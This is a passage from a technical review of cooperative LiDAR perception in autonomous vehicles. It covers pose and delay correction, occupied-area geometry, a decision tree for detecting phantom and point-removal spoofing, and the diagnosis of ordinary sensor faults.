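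Tracking reduced the typical error in the estimated shift from 0.48 to 0.41 metres for fresh messages and from 0.61 to 0.41 metres for messages 400 milliseconds old. Average precision at 70% overlap was 62.2 for the ego vehicle alone, 63.2 with uncorrected roadside boxes and 66.6 with tracking. It reached 69.5 with the dataset's own corrections, which rely on human labels and are unavailable on the road.

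These gains are in vehicle detection, which tolerates more misalignment than a fault check on a pedestrian. A box around a car 1.8 metres wide still has a 50% overlap (intersection over union) with the true box after a sideways shift of 0.6 metres. A pedestrian's box half a metre wide has no overlap after a shift of half a metre, so a remaining error of 0.41 metres is serious.

*How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception* (2026) reports a much smaller benefit from correction. In its simulation, accuracy fell from 91 to 82 as pose noise grew to 1 metre, and explicit correction recovered only about one point. However, the roadside unit's simulated pose was exact, so the detector could already rely on it. The benefit also depends on the kind of noise. In a simulation by Sun and colleagues, correction gained 0.6 points when the error changed at random between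 frames and 8.9 points when it persisted as it does in V2X-Seq. Tests with random noise therefore probably understate the benefit of correction on real roads.

### Compensating for delay

A vehicle can update a moving object's position by estimating the object's velocity from two successive positions and moving it forward by velocity times delay. If the velocity estimate is wrong by 1 m/s, the position error after 100 milliseconds is 10 centimetres, compared with the 1.5 metres without correction. The method assumes constant velocity, which is reasonable only for short delays. If a car is braking at 8 m/s², its predicted position is off by 4 centimetres after 100 milliseconds and by 64 centimetres after 400.

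Zhang, Jin and colleagues apply this to clusters of LiDAR points. They find the rotation and shift that move a cluster from its position in one sweep to that in the next, then scale that motion to the length of the delay. In their test, each scan had a 50% chance of being delayed by 100 milliseconds. Without compensation, their check detected 35% of added objects and 15% of removed ones at a false-positive rate below 5%. With compensation, it detected 60% and 40%. Pose errors of up to 0.2 metres and 0.2 degrees reduced the detection rate by only 3.1 percentage points.

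In these tests, timing mattered far more than pose, whereas Sun and colleagues found the reverse. With good alignment, increasing the delay from 0 to 400 milliseconds lowered their average precision by 2.3 points, while poor alignment lowered it by 6.3. The results are compatible, because the real pose errors in V2X-Seq were often several times larger than 0.2 metres and the method already compensated for motion. A designer should measure both errors on the intended vehicles before deciding which to work on.

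Systems that share neural-network features use learned versions of the same idea. *Asynchrony-Robust Collaborative Perception via Bird's Eye View Flow* (2023) estimates a map of motion in the scene and uses it to move late features. *EgoRefine* (2026) describes other methods that forecast new features or follow object trajectories. For a fault check, forecast features have the same weakness as filled-in points, whereas moving measured points at least keeps the shape the neighbour recorded.

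Pose errors and delay are harder to correct together. *CoAnchor* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on V2V4Real, a dataset recorded by two real vehicles. It delayed the neighbour's data by 100 milliseconds and measured average precision at 50% overlap. A method that compensates for delay scored 78.8. Adding a separate pose correction before it lowered the score to 73.2, even with no added pose error. With pose noise of 0.6 metres and 0.6 degrees, the combination scored 60.7, slightly below the 62.2 the ego vehicle scored alone.

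Li and colleagues examined one failure in which a single wrongly matched pair of objects made the whole pose estimate wrong. Their method gives less weight to pairs whose positions disagree over several frames or with the ego vehicle's current view. With the same pose noise and a 200-millisecond delay, it scored 67.0, compared with 61.0 for the older combination. Even recent methods still lose some performance. With an irregular 300-millisecond delay, the method in *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception* (2026) fell from 0.76 to 0.71 as the noise grew from 0.1 metres and 0.1 degrees to 0.5 metres and 0.5 degrees.

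### Telling a wrong pose from a false object

A wrong pose affects many objects in a regular pattern, while a phantom or removal attack usually leaves the rest of the scene in place.

| Cause | How the two scans disagree |
|---|---|
| Position error | Every object moves by the same distance in the same direction |
| Heading error | Every object moves sideways, and distant objects move farther |
| Wrong timestamp on a vehicle's pose | Every object moves along that vehicle's direction of travel |
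| Delay without motion compensation | Moving objects lag behind their true positions, while stationary ones line up |
| Phantom or hidden object | One object has no counterpart, while the others line up |

Suppose a parked car, a lamp post and the pedestrian should be visible to both vehicles. If all three appear 0.4 metres further left in the neighbour's scan, the likely cause is a position error. If the car and the lamp post line up but the pedestrian is missing from one scan, the pose is probably right and the pedestrian needs checking.

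Zhang, Cheng and colleagues automate a similar test for a single vehicle with a map. From the map and an estimated pose, their algorithm predicts what the LiDAR should record, then matches the prediction to the real scan. If the fit is poor, it repeats the match once for each sector, leaving that sector out of both. Each point's matching score is at most 1, so the number of points minus the total score measures how much of the scan remains unexplained. If removing one sector makes the rest fit, the error lies in that sector. If no removal helps, the pose estimate is suspect.

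The design assumes that a spoofer affects no more than 8 degrees of the scan. Newer spoofers affect more than 80 degrees, so the sector to remove could cover over a fifth of the scan. The rest might still contain enough walls and poles for a match, but the match would be less certain on a street with few landmarks.

Pose correction can also hide the fault the vehicle is looking for. Suppose the only detected object in the ego vehicle's scan is a phantom, one metre from a real pedestrian in the neighbour's scan. The tracker by Sun and colleagues accepts matches up to 2.5 metres apart, so it could treat the two as one object and the gap as a pose error. With one anchor per message and the same settings, k settles at about 0.08. After ten messages, or one second, the correction would have moved the neighbour's pedestrian more than half a metre towards the phantom. Aligning on fixed structures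 or requiring several anchors to agree avoids this.

### From an obstacle to its occupied area

Once the scans are aligned, the ego vehicle marks the ground that each one leaves in doubt. Zhang, Li and colleagues define an obstacle's occupied area as the ground it covers plus the ground it hides from the sensor. After removing mapped infrastructure and ground points and grouping the rest by detector box, the ego vehicle calculates this area in four steps:

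1. Project each obstacle point straight down, which marks the ground beneath the visible surface.
2. Extend the laser ray through each point until it meets the ground, which marks the end of the shadow.
3. Draw the convex hull of both sets of ground points, meaning the smallest shape without dents that contains them all.
4. Widen the hull to allow for measurement noise and for the gaps between points.

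The height threshold that separates ground from obstacles works only on flat ground. If the road ahead slopes upward at 2%, it is 60 centimetres higher after 30 metres, so the software would treat the road as an obstacle. Zhang, Jin and colleagues instead fit a plane to the ground points. Their algorithm tries many planes through random samples of points and keeps the one that fits the most points.

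The 2023 paper describes a single hull around all the points that fall outside every box. If some of these points lie on the left pavement and others on the right, the hull also covers the road between them. Splitting the points into clusters and drawing a hull around each would avoid this.

Step 2 follows from similar triangles. Let the sensor be at height H, and let the laser strike a point at height h and horizontal distance d. The ray drops by H − h over the distance d, so it reaches the ground at

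D = d · H / (H − h)

The shadow's length is D − d = d · h / (H − h). *Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula to predict the shadow of a detected object. For a sensor 2 metres high and an obstacle 1.5 metres high at 10 metres, D = 10 × 2 / 0.5 = 40 metres. The shadow begins at the obstacle, so it is 30 metres long.

If this obstacle is the back of a car 2 metres wide, the hull widens from 2 metres at the car to 8 metres at the far end. It covers 150 square metres, although the car stands on only about 9. Most of the occupied area is therefore ground the vehicle has not seen, and a neighbour on the other side may be able to show that much of it is clear.

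The shadow grows rapidly as the obstacle's height approaches the sensor's:

| Height of obstacle 10 m away | Shadow ends at |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 13.3 m |
| 1.0 m | 20 m |
| 1.5 m | 40 m |
| 1.8 m | 100 m |
| 1.95 m | 400 m |
| 2.0 m or more | Never |

If the obstacle is 2 metres high, the ray is horizontal and never meets the ground, so the shadow has no end. For taller obstacles, the ray points upwards and the formula gives a negative distance. A point 2.5 metres high would produce D = −40 metres, which is behind the sensor. Software that used this value would draw a hull containing the ego vehicle.

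The area must therefore stop at the LiDAR's maximum range, and Hau and colleagues limit shadow length for this reason. The limit also matters for the shadows of ordinary road users. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 20 metres away would cast a shadow ending 133 metres from the sensor, beyond the range of a 100-metre LiDAR.

For step 4, each edge of the hull lies on a line, with the area on one side of it. If a is a vector perpendicular to the edge and b is a constant, points inside the area satisfy a·x + b ≤ 0. Moving the edge outwards by a distance ζ changes this condition to a·x + b ≤ ‖a‖ζ. The 2023 paper defines edges by their slope, which is undefined for an edge parallel to the y-axis, so the vector form is safer in software.

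The margin ζ is the sum of a bound on the measurement noise and a bound on the distance between neighbouring points. With beams 0.4 degrees apart vertically, the points on an upright surface are 7 centimetres apart at 10 metres and 35 centimetres apart at 50 metres. If the noise bound is 5 centimetres, the margin is 12 centimetres at 10 metres and 40 centimetres at 50 metres.

This margin does not include pose errors or delay. At 20 metres, noise and spacing account for 19 centimetres, while a position error of 0.2 metres and a heading error of 0.2 degrees could add another 27 centimetres. A system on real roads would therefore need more than twice the margin at that distance. A wider margin also makes a phantom near a real obstacle harder to detect.

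### Why the area contains the whole obstacle

A LiDAR records only part of an obstacle's surface, so an area built from its points might not contain the entire object. Lemma 1 in the 2023 paper shows that an obstacle's occupied area contains its complete outline on the ground if the obstacle does not stand in the occupied area of any other obstacle that the vehicle sees.

Zhang, Li and colleagues treat the visible and hidden parts separately in their proof. They assume that every visible point on the obstacle lies within ζ of a recorded point. The hull contains the recorded point, so widening the hull by ζ includes the visible point.

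A hidden point p has a visible point p* in front of it on the same laser ray. When extended, this ray meets the ground at p₀. Seen from above, p lies on the line segment between p* and p₀. The hull is convex and contains both endpoints, so it contains every point between them, including p.

If the ray does not meet the ground, p₀ does not exist. The argument still holds for any part of the obstacle within range if we instead use the point where the ray reaches maximum range.

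The assumption about visible points is less likely to hold for distant objects or surfaces that reflect poorly. In the KITTI dataset, Hau and colleagues counted an average of 207 points per pedestrian at 10 to 15 metres but only 16 at 45 to 50 metres. If a dark coat returns no light, the nearest recorded point may be much more than ζ away.

The condition about other obstacles also fails often in traffic, for example when a pedestrian stands partly behind a parked car. The pedestrian's own area may then be too small, but the hidden part lies in the car's shadow, so the areas of all obstacles together still cover the pedestrian.

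Lemma 1 guarantees that the area contains the obstacle, but not that it contains the full shadow. In the earlier example, the highest beam to strike the car could land as low as 1.43 metres, 7 centimetres below the roof. The calculated shadow would then end at 35 metres instead of 40, and the 12-centimetre margin would not cover the difference. Those last 5 metres of road would have no label, although the vehicle has not observed them.

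### Free, occupied and unknown

A three-state occupancy map avoids this problem by marking ground as free only when there is evidence that it is free. Zhang, Jin and colleagues build such a map from each scan. They keep the points on the road, remove the ground points and group the rest into clusters by density, without using the detector's boxes. They then mark the convex hull of each cluster as occupied.

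The method finds free ground by dividing the area around the LiDAR into 360 one-degree sectors. In the basic version, the ground between the sensor and the nearest non-ground point in each sector counts as free. Everything else counts as unknown, including all ground more than 50 metres away.

"Occupied" here excludes the shadow, which the 2023 system includes in its occupied area. For the car at 10 metres, the map marks the cluster of points on the car as occupied and the ground behind it as unknown. The basic version leaves those sectors unknown out to 50 metres, although the LiDAR can detect the road again beyond 40 metres.

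A refined version recovers some of that ground. It also divides the points into rings, one for each laser beam, so every point belongs to one sector and one ring. Where several consecutive rings in a sector contain only ground points, the software marks the strip between them as free. It then checks that no obstacle points are above the strip.

The limit is 50 metres because LiDAR points quickly become sparse with distance. On open road, Hau and colleagues counted 1,295 points in a patch 2 metres square within 5 metres of the LiDAR, 196 at 15 to 20 metres and only 10 at 45 to 50 metres. The rings of points on the road also spread apart. With a sensor 2 metres high and beams 0.4 degrees apart, if one beam hits the road at 50 metres, the next hits it at about 61 metres. Just beyond the first ring, the second beam passes 35 centimetres above the road, so it could miss a person lying there, and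 "free" at that distance can only mean free of taller objects.

The finished map consists of polygons with about 300 to 1,000 corners in total and takes up around 10 kilobytes. At ten maps a second, one vehicle would send 0.8 Mbit/s. This is far less than raw points require, but without them the receiver cannot repeat the sender's analysis.

### Why unknown ground is not free

Suppose a cyclist is riding behind the parked car, where only the neighbour can see them. In a three-state map, the ego vehicle marks that ground as unknown, so the neighbour's report adds an obstacle without contradicting the map. If the ego vehicle had marked the ground as free, the same report would contradict the map, and the vehicle might reject the warning as false.

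Missing returns pose a greater danger. The removal attack that makes a sensor discard true echoes can blank out a sector of about 45 degrees. The basic method finds no obstacle there, so a literal implementation would mark the whole sector as free up to 50 metres, or about 980 square metres of road, without any measurements.

The refined version could still count a gap between two rings of ground points as free. Its published pseudocode accepts a group of points if none belong to an obstacle and all belong to the ground, and an empty group passes both tests. Software should therefore require a minimum number of ground returns in each group. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues take a similar precaution when they predict a scan from a map. Their algorithm sets every sector to maximum range, shortens the range when it finds a nearer point, and then deletes the sectors whose range never changed.

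The shape of an empty region can help explain why it is empty. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2022) searches an area 10 metres wide and 30 metres long in front of the vehicle for regions without points. If a detected object could have cast the shadow, the region is ordinary. Otherwise, the method looks for an undetected obstacle at the region's near end, since an object hidden from the detector still blocks the laser.

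*Categorized Grid and Unknown Space Causes for LiDAR-based Dynamic Occupancy Grids* (2024) distinguishes unknown ground that is outside the field of view, hidden by an obstacle, or within view but not sensed. The last category matters most in a fault check. Dirt, a failed sensor part, a dark surface or a removal attack can produce it.

Delay also affects which ground a vehicle can treat as free. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues move an occupied region forward in time, they subtract its new position from the free ground. The ground it has left stays unknown, because the scan never showed the road there. A car coming from outside the neighbour's view at 15 m/s could also move 1.5 metres into the free region in 100 milliseconds. A cautious design would therefore shrink each free region by the distance such a car could have travelled since the scan.

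Even when many vehicles share their maps, some ground stays unknown. In simulated scenes with three to five connected vehicles, the honest vehicles' maps covered 99.9% of the area within 10 metres of the ego vehicle and 95.6% within 30 metres. Coverage would be lower on a road with only one neighbouring vehicle.

The coverage information in European collective perception messages can show a receiver which ground is unknown. *A Survey and Tutorial of Redundancy Mitigation for Vehicular Cooperative Perception* (2025) explains that this information accounts for obstacles and their shadows, and that it replaced a container for free space in the 2019 proposal. It is optional, so if a neighbour leaves it out, the ego vehicle should treat the ground between the reported objects as unknown.

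## Comparing two views and naming the fault

Once the scans line up, the ego vehicle can check whether the neighbour's data support what its own LiDAR recorded. Zhang and colleagues do this with a decision tree for fault detection, identification and isolation (FDII). Detection means noticing a fault, identification means naming its type, and isolation means removing the corrupted data. The tree either confirms that an obstacle is real or attributes the disagreement between the scans to one of the attacks in the 2023 threat model.

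### The decision tree

The tree relies on a test that its designers call a scan match. The ego vehicle projects a group of its own obstacle points onto the ground and checks whether each one lies inside the neighbour's occupied area, including the margin for noise and point spacing. If even one point lies outside, the match fails. Zhang and colleagues apply the test in this order:

1. Take one box from the ego vehicle's detector. Find the neighbour's points inside the same box, and work out the ground they cover and hide.
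2. Run a scan match between the ego vehicle's points in the box and that area. A pass means a real obstacle, and a failure means a phantom obstacle.
3. Remove the points in the box and repeat with the next one.
4. After the last box, look for leftover points above the ground. If there are none, report no further obstacle or attack.
5. If there are some, run a scan match between them and the area from the neighbour's leftover points. A failure means removal type 1 or 2 (PRA1 or PRA2). A pass means removal type 3 (PRA3) or an adversarial object.

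The method uses the ego vehicle's boxes to sort the points in both scans. If the ego vehicle's detector misses a pedestrian, the neighbour's points on that pedestrian also count as leftovers, even if the neighbour's detector found the pedestrian. Step 5 can then use those points.

A further check separates the first two removal types. In PRA1, none of the ego vehicle's leftover points lie inside the neighbour's area, while in PRA2 some of them do.

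### The tests on the street scene

In the earlier street example, the ego vehicle is at (0, 0), the pedestrian at (20, 0) and the neighbour at (40, 3.5). To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the pedestrian as a flat panel half a metre wide. Two lines of sight from the neighbour, one past each edge of the panel, bound the strip that the pedestrian hides:

y = 0.25 + 0.1625 · (x − 20)  and  y = −0.25 + 0.1875 · (x − 20)

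At x = 12, where the false points are, the lines are at y = −1.05 and y = −1.75. With the margin of 0.19 metres on each side, the neighbour's area there runs from y = −1.94 to y = −0.86.

| Case | Ego vehicle's points | Neighbour's area at that x | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, in a box | x = 20, y from −0.25 to 0.25 | −0.44 to 0.44 | Inside: real obstacle |
| Phantom, in a box | x = 12, y from −0.25 to 0.25 | Empty | Outside: phantom obstacle |
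| Narrow false cluster, no box | x = 12, y from −0.25 to 0.25 | −1.94 to −0.86 | All outside: PRA1 |
| Wide false cluster, no box | x = 12, y from −1.3 to 1.3 | −1.94 to −0.86 | Partly outside: PRA2 |
| Narrow false cluster, no box, neighbour moved to (40, 0) | x = 12, y from −0.25 to 0.25 | −0.54 to 0.54 | Inside: PRA3 or adversarial object |
| Pedestrian, no box | x = 20, y from −0.25 to 0.25 | −0.44 to 0.44 | Inside: PRA3 or adversarial object |

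The removal type describes the neighbour's view, not the attacker's method, so it can change as the vehicles move.

In the last row, the result is the same whatever caused the detector to miss the pedestrian. Road tests by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues showed that detectors also miss people when there is no attack. The tree would still report an attack whenever a missed pedestrian's points remained in the scan outside every box.

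### Lemma 2

Lemma 2 in the 2023 paper states the rules formally. Let Pₖ be the ego vehicle's points in box k, projected onto the ground, and let Uₖ be the neighbour's occupied area for the same box. P₀ and U₀ are the equivalents for the leftover points. P \ U is the set of points in P that lie outside U, and ∅ is the empty set.

- If Pₖ \ Uₖ ≠ ∅, the obstacle is a phantom.
- If Pₖ \ Uₖ = ∅, the obstacle is real.
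- If P₀ \ U₀ ≠ ∅, the attack is PRA1 or PRA2.
- If P₀ \ U₀ = ∅, the attack is PRA3 or an adversarial object.

Applied literally, the last rule would report an attack whenever an ordinary road is empty, because P₀ \ U₀ is also empty when there are no leftover points. Step 4 of the tree prevents this by stopping before the last rule is reached.

In the proof, the neighbour records no points from a phantom, so Uₖ is empty and the ego vehicle's points lie outside it. A real obstacle passes because, by Lemma 1, the neighbour's area contains the obstacle's whole outline, including the side facing the ego vehicle. The result for a removal attack depends on how much of the false cluster lies in the ground that the real obstacle hides from the neighbour.

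The proof then infers the attack from the result, which is valid only if nothing else can produce the same result. The threat model ensures this by assuming that at most one attack occurs and by leaving out ordinary faults. On a real road, the tree would mislabel any other cause of disagreement as one of these attacks.

Zhang and colleagues' presentation slides list two premises behind the design: an attacker cannot remove measured data, and only the victim can see the fake obstacle. The discarding attack is a known exception to the first, and after it the tree stops at step 4 and reports nothing. The flat mirror is a known exception to the second, and the tree could confirm its phantom as real.

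### Why two causes share one label

The last two rows of the street table have the same result because the scan match checks only whether points lie inside an area. In PRA3, the ego vehicle's leftover points are false and happen to lie in the pedestrian's shadow, as seen from the neighbour. With an adversarial object, the leftover points are real returns from the object's near side, and they lie inside the neighbour's area by Lemma 1.

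The distance between the two vehicles' points is a clue. In the PRA3 example, the false cluster is 8 metres in front of the neighbour's points, while returns from two sides of one pedestrian are about half a metre apart. But an 8-metre gap doesn't prove that the nearer points are false. The detector could have failed to recognise a real object at 12 metres, with the pedestrian behind it at 20 metres. The ego vehicle would then record the object and nothing behind it, and the neighbour would record the pedestrian and nothing in the pedestrian's shadow. The removal attack produces the same two scans, so no rule that uses only these scans can distinguish the two causes. A third vehicle to one side could distinguish them by scanning the ground 12 metres ahead of the ego vehicle.

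The shared label does little harm to the driving decision, because something real is present in both cases. It matters more when warning other vehicles, since only the adversarial object is likely to endanger every passing vehicle that uses the same detector.

### The CARLA scenes

Zhang and colleagues tested the tree in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They placed two vehicles 20 metres apart on a straight line. In three of the four scenes, a pedestrian stood between them, 12 metres from the ego vehicle and 8 metres from the neighbour. The three attack scenes had false points centred 8 metres ahead of the ego vehicle.

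With no attack, both vehicles recorded the pedestrian and the tree reported no attack. The phantom was a cylinder with a radius of 1 metre that only the ego vehicle recorded. The same area was empty in the neighbour's view, so the tree reported a phantom. For the removal attacks, the researchers replaced true measurements inside a cylinder with Gaussian noise. When the radius was 1.3 metres, part of the noise was in the neighbour's view, and the tree reported PRA2. When it was 0.4 metres, the pedestrian blocked the neighbour's view of the noise, and the tree reported PRA3.

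All four classifications matched the simulated attack. However, the PRA3 result is more specific than the tree's output, which is "PRA3 or adversarial object". The researchers knew which of the two they had simulated.

That scene was also close to the boundary between two labels. If the pedestrian was half a metre wide, the hidden strip would have measured 0.75 metres across at the centre of the noise, slightly less than the cylinder's 0.8-metre width. The cylinder would fit only because of the margin, which would widen the strip to about 0.96 metres with the sensor from the street example.

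The study shows that the rules work as intended in simple scenes, but not how often they would fail on a road. It reports one outcome per scene and no true-positive or false-positive rates. Even if the four scenes were a random sample of traffic, four correct results would be consistent with an error rate of up to 53% at 95% confidence. The scenes contained no other traffic to block either vehicle's view, and the paper reports no pose error. No scene included an adversarial object or PRA1, so the study did not test two of the five attack cases in the threat model.

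### When the neighbour records nothing

An empty area in the neighbour's data can mean that the ground is clear or that the neighbour cannot see it. The tree counts either case as evidence of a phantom.

Suppose a tall lorry 2.5 metres wide stands in the ego vehicle's lane, from 25 to 33 metres ahead. The pedestrian at 20 metres is nearer than the lorry and in plain view of the ego vehicle, but the lorry completely blocks the neighbour's view of the pedestrian. None of the neighbour's points fall inside the pedestrian's box, so the scan match fails and the tree labels a real pedestrian a phantom.

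Lemma 2 doesn't cover this case, because Lemma 1 requires the obstacle to stand outside the occupied areas of all others. The later step that forms the unsafe region combines all of the neighbour's areas, including the lorry's shadow, so the ground where the pedestrian stands would stay in that region unless the isolation step had already deleted the pedestrian's points.

Comparing each box with all of the neighbour's areas would prevent this false alarm, but a phantom in the lorry's shadow would then pass as real. The tree needs a third result, "unverified". Obstacle points in the neighbour's data at the disputed place support the obstacle, and ground returns there count against it. If the neighbour has neither, the obstacle stays unverified and the vehicle should keep avoiding it.

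*A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch, 2020) makes this distinction with Dempster–Shafer theory, which treats ignorance separately from disbelief. For each sensor, the method divides a total belief of 1 between "exists", "does not exist" and "unknown". If the sensor should have detected the object but did not, the method assigns belief to "does not exist". If another object blocks the sensor's view, the method assigns all the belief to "unknown", which has no effect on the combined result.

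Suppose the ego vehicle gives the pedestrian 0.9 for "exists" and 0.1 for "unknown". The probability of existence is the first number plus half the second, or 0.95. A neighbour behind the lorry leaves it at 0.95. If a neighbour with a clear view and the same reliability records nothing, it puts 0.9 on "does not exist" and 0.1 on "unknown". The combination rule multiplies the beliefs, discards the contradictory product (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) and rescales the remaining 0.19:

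- exists: 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.19 = 0.47
- does not exist: 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.19 = 0.47
- unknown: 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.19 = 0.05

The probability falls to 0.5. The clear view matters, but it doesn't settle which sensor is right.

This approach depends on knowing what the neighbour can see. In *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025), each vehicle or roadside unit sends an estimate of its field of view, so that the receiver doesn't penalise the sender for missing an object it could not have seen. The estimate comes from ray tracing on the point cloud, which takes the farthest return in each horizontal direction as the limit of the visible ground.

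False points can distort such estimates. Suppose the lorry blocks one of the neighbour's beams at 12 metres, and a single false point appears in the same direction at 25 metres. Ray tracing would count the ground behind the lorry as visible, and the pedestrian's absence from the scan would look like a contradiction. In *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation*, Hallyburton, Hunt and colleagues (2025) found large distortions after adding at most 150 false points, far fewer than current spoofers can inject.

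One method replaces ray tracing with a neural network that predicts how likely each ground cell is to be visible. It runs the network several times with some connections switched off at random, and treats cells where the predictions vary widely as uncertain. Attacks absent from the training data raised this uncertainty, so it can serve as a warning. A simpler safeguard for a fault check is to require ground returns from the disputed place, so that one distant false point cannot make the ground in front of it count as clear.

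### Which of two vehicles is wrong

The tree always attributes a disagreement to the ego vehicle's scan. The assumption that an attacker can spoof only one LiDAR doesn't justify this, because the spoofed LiDAR could be the neighbour's. If a removal attack deletes the pedestrian from the neighbour's scan, the ego vehicle's detector still draws a correct box. The neighbour's scan has no points inside that box, so the tree reports a phantom in the ego vehicle's data.

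Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, distinguish fault detection, which establishes that something is wrong, from fault identification, which finds the faulty component. Two scans are enough for detection. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) applies a theorem about networks of computers that test one another to show what identification requires. To identify up to t faulty units from any set of test results, the number of units n must satisfy

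n ≥ 2t + 1

Each unit must also be tested by at least t others, and a third condition rules out groups that test too few units outside the group. Identifying one faulty unit therefore requires at least three units. With only two vehicles, the disagreement looks the same whether the ego vehicle or its neighbour is wrong.

With a third vehicle, C, the comparison results depend on which scan is faulty. If the ego vehicle's scan is faulty, it disagrees with the scans from the neighbour and C, which agree with each other. If the neighbour's scan is faulty, the scans from the ego vehicle and C agree. Three vehicles that all compare scans with one another meet every condition for t = 1.

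Extra vehicles help only if there are enough comparisons between them. In an example from the same paper, five units form a ring and each tests only the next one. Five units would be enough to identify two faults if they tested each other more, but here each unit has only one tester, so the system can reliably identify only one fault. Five vehicles in a convoy would have a similar weakness if each compared scans only with the vehicle ahead.

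On the road, n should count only units that can see the disputed ground. These need not all be vehicles, because the 2022 framework covers any perception modules with comparable outputs, such as camera and LiDAR detectors. The ego vehicle's own camera could therefore supply the third view. The theorem also holds only for a limited number of faults. If two of three units share an error, such as the same mirror image, the majority will be wrong.

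### One stray point

The scan match fails if even one point lies outside the neighbour's area, because it assumes that noise never exceeds a known bound. But real scans contain occasional outliers, for example from rain or from pulses that partly hit an object's edge.

In the street example, 85 of the ego vehicle's points lie on the pedestrian. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of falling outside the area, the probability of a false phantom report is

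1 − 0.999⁸⁵ ≈ 8%

per sweep, or nearly one false report a second at 10 Hz. At half the distance, about four times as many pulses hit the pedestrian and the probability rises to 29%. The test becomes more likely to reject a real pedestrian as the vehicle gets closer.

A tolerance on the number of outlying points would solve this problem. Suppose the match failed only if at least 9 of the 85 points were outside. Even if each point had a 1% chance of being outside, random outliers would cause a false report in about one in five million sweeps, compared with more than half of sweeps under the strict rule.

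Counting points doesn't help with pose errors, which move all the points together. If the neighbour's scan is 0.3 metres too far to one side, about 22% of the ego vehicle's points on the pedestrian, or 19 points, fall outside the area, which is enough to fail the tolerant test too. The test therefore needs a margin wide enough to cover the pose error, as well as a point tolerance that covers the outliers.

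Leftover points need a similar rule, since one raindrop above the height threshold is enough to take the decision tree past step 4. A single point and the end of its shadow also define only a line, so the software needs a minimum cluster size before it can draw a hull.

### Putting ordinary faults through the tree

Many disagreements will come from sensors that are dirty, worn or out of alignment. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) groups such faults by cause: hardware, environment, calibration, software, or a combination of these. In LiDAR, a weak laser shortens the range, a worn light detector adds spurious points, and dirt blocks part of the view. The paper's open-source toolkit can add 27 kinds of LiDAR fault to recorded data, at four levels of severity.

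The 2023 tree has no labels for these faults. Following its rules gives these results:

| Fault | If the ego vehicle's LiDAR has it | If the neighbour's LiDAR has it |
|---|---|---|
| Dead sector or dirt | No boxes or leftover points there, so "no obstacle" | Real obstacles have no matching points, so "phantom" |
| Weak laser | Distant obstacles go missing, so "no obstacle" | Distant real obstacles become "phantoms" |
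| Sensor turned by 2 degrees | Real obstacles become "phantoms" | Real obstacles become "phantoms" |
| Spurious points | Leftover points, so usually "PRA1 or PRA2" | A larger leftover area, which can turn PRA1 into PRA2 or PRA3 |

The turned sensor is especially dangerous. At 20 metres, a 2-degree error moves the pedestrian 0.7 metres sideways, so the ego vehicle's box contains none of the neighbour's pedestrian points. The tree classifies the box as a phantom and removes it. The ego vehicle's scan has no leftover points, so the tree then reports no further obstacle, although the neighbour has recorded the pedestrian correctly.

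Several comparisons together can show that the cause is a turned sensor, though a single one cannot. Antonante and colleagues look for the smallest set of faults that explains all the test results. If ten parked cars all appear to be phantoms, and the neighbour's data shows ten cars shifted to one side by the same angle, one turned sensor is a better explanation than ten attacks. Their monitors usually ran in under 5 milliseconds, a small part of the 100 milliseconds between sweeps.

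### Finding a dead sector

Geissler and colleagues studied patterns of disagreement over time in simulated roadside sensors. They calculated a miss ratio for each sensor:

miss ratio = misses / (misses + observations)

A sensor's failure to detect an object counts as a miss only if another sensor reported the object and the first sensor had a clear view of it. In one test, two 16-beam LiDARs stood at opposite corners of a CARLA intersection, with about 18 tracked objects in each frame. The researchers gave one LiDAR a blind sector, as mud on its cover would. Its miss ratio rose, and once the blind sector was large enough, the estimated probability that objects existed in the middle of the intersection fell.

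The researchers concluded that the miss ratio can identify the faulty LiDAR even with only two sensors. This identification relies on knowing what kind of fault to expect, so it does not contradict the rule that identifying one fault takes three units. In another of their simulations, a radar began to report false objects, and the miss ratios of the radars on either side rose because they could not confirm those objects. With two sensors, a high miss ratio for the first could therefore mean that it is blind or that the second is reporting false objects.

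The position of the misses can help to distinguish a blind sector from false objects, because a blind sector stays at the same angle to its sensor, while false objects can appear anywhere in the other sensor's view. This takes time to establish. Geissler and colleagues averaged their results over 5-second intervals, in which a car at 60 km/h travels 83 metres. Miss ratios are therefore suited to finding a sensor that needs cleaning or repair, but too slow for deciding whether to brake for the pedestrian.

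### Finding a constant offset

The same research group simulated a row of twelve radars along a motorway and turned one out of alignment. An error of a few degrees raised that radar's miss ratio and lowered the estimated probability of objects within about 100 metres of it. The other radars' overlapping views made the fault easy to locate.

Two vehicles can detect an offset but cannot tell from it whose sensor has moved. *V2I-Calib* (2024) measures the overall overlap between objects detected by a vehicle and by a roadside LiDAR, and uses it to monitor their alignment in real time. A lasting drop in overlap would reveal an offset, though either sensor could be the cause. Offsets can distort the merged picture even when both sensors work. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can improve* (2026) examined the effects of measurement errors, lost messages and inaccurate satellite positioning,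 and identified "ghost vehicles" that arise during fusion as a key problem. A ghost vehicle could appear, for example, if two reports of one car are too far apart for the software to match them.

Each vehicle can look for the cause in its own data. *FlowCalib* (Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp, 2026) checks LiDAR alignment using the apparent motion of stationary objects. When a vehicle drives straight ahead, a lamp post should approach parallel to the direction of travel. If the LiDAR has turned by 2 degrees, the post's path through the scan is tilted by 2 degrees. A neural network uses this motion across the whole scan to detect whether the sensor is misaligned.

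On artificially rotated scans from nuScenes, the network detected 90% of errors between 2 and 5 degrees and about 80% of those between 0.5 and 2 degrees, but it also wrongly flagged 26% of well-aligned scans. It found 96% of errors that turned the sensor only left or right, but 25% of those that only tilted it up or down, because such a tilt moves all points in much the same way. The researchers removed moving objects using the dataset's human labels, which a vehicle on the road would not have.

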